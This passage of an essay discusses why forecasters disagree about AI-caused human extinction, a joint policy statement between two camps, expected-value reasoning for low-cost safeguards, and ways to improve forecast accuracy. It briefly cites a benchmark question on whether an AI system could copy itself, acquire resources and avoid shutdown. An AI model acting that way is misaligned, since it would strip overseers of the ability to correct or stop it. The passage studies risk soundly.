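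The project did rule out some explanations for the disagreement. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. The two groups also largely agreed about whether AI would surpass people, both putting the chance at around 90% by 2100.

Events in the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. One of the best questions the researchers found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. But even large relative changes in the sceptics' estimates barely affect a gap measured in points. If a sceptic tripled her estimate from 0.12% to 0.36%, the gap would shrink by only 0.24 points.

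Much of the remaining disagreement was a difference in frames. The sceptics thought a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed very strong evidence, and they expected change to be slow enough for people to respond. The concerned group thought building something more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody showed otherwise. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

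The lack of convergence doesn't prove that either side was resisting evidence. Participants mostly exchanged arguments, and people who had already heard those arguments had little reason to change their minds. The institute had also chosen people with firm and opposing views, so a more typical group might have changed their views more.

Even so, the result suggests that a government waiting for AI tests in 2030 to settle the argument about extinction will probably be disappointed. It would do better to look for policies that make sense to both sides.

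Members of the AI Futures Project and the authors of *AI as Normal Technology* did something like this in the joint statement they published in November 2025. Besides their points about benchmarks and the effects of very capable AI, they agreed that:

- AI that can do everything people can may not arrive this decade;
- nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend;
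- AI should not control critical systems;
- governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to build much more powerful AI.

They also supported transparency and auditing of AI companies.

People with very different forecasts can agree on such measures because the measures are worth taking even when the probability of catastrophe is low. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 unit and would avoid a loss of 1,000 units if a catastrophe were coming. The rule is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so even a forecaster who puts it at 0.12% should support the rule. A long pause that cost 50 units and avoided the same loss would be worth it only above 5%, so forecasters at 0.12% and 20% would disagree about it.

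The statement has no probabilities or dates that anyone could score, and nobody measured the collaborators' views before and after they wrote it. It clarifies their positions, but it can't show that working together improved their forecasts.

### What has improved accuracy

The best evidence for making estimates more accurate is for averaging and correcting probabilities. Devil's advocates have improved decisions in laboratory experiments. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helped analysts identify useful evidence but did not help them reach better answers. The work on AI risk clarified a disagreement but did not show that anybody became more accurate.

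Researchers already average forecasts of AI progress, but there seems to be no published trial of ACH or an appointed critic on them. The AI Digest's yearly survey could include one at little cost. The organisers could randomly assign some respondents to fill in an ACH matrix with their own hypotheses, and others to read a critique by someone who sincerely disagrees with them. After the year ended, they could compare both groups' scores with those of respondents who had answered as usual.
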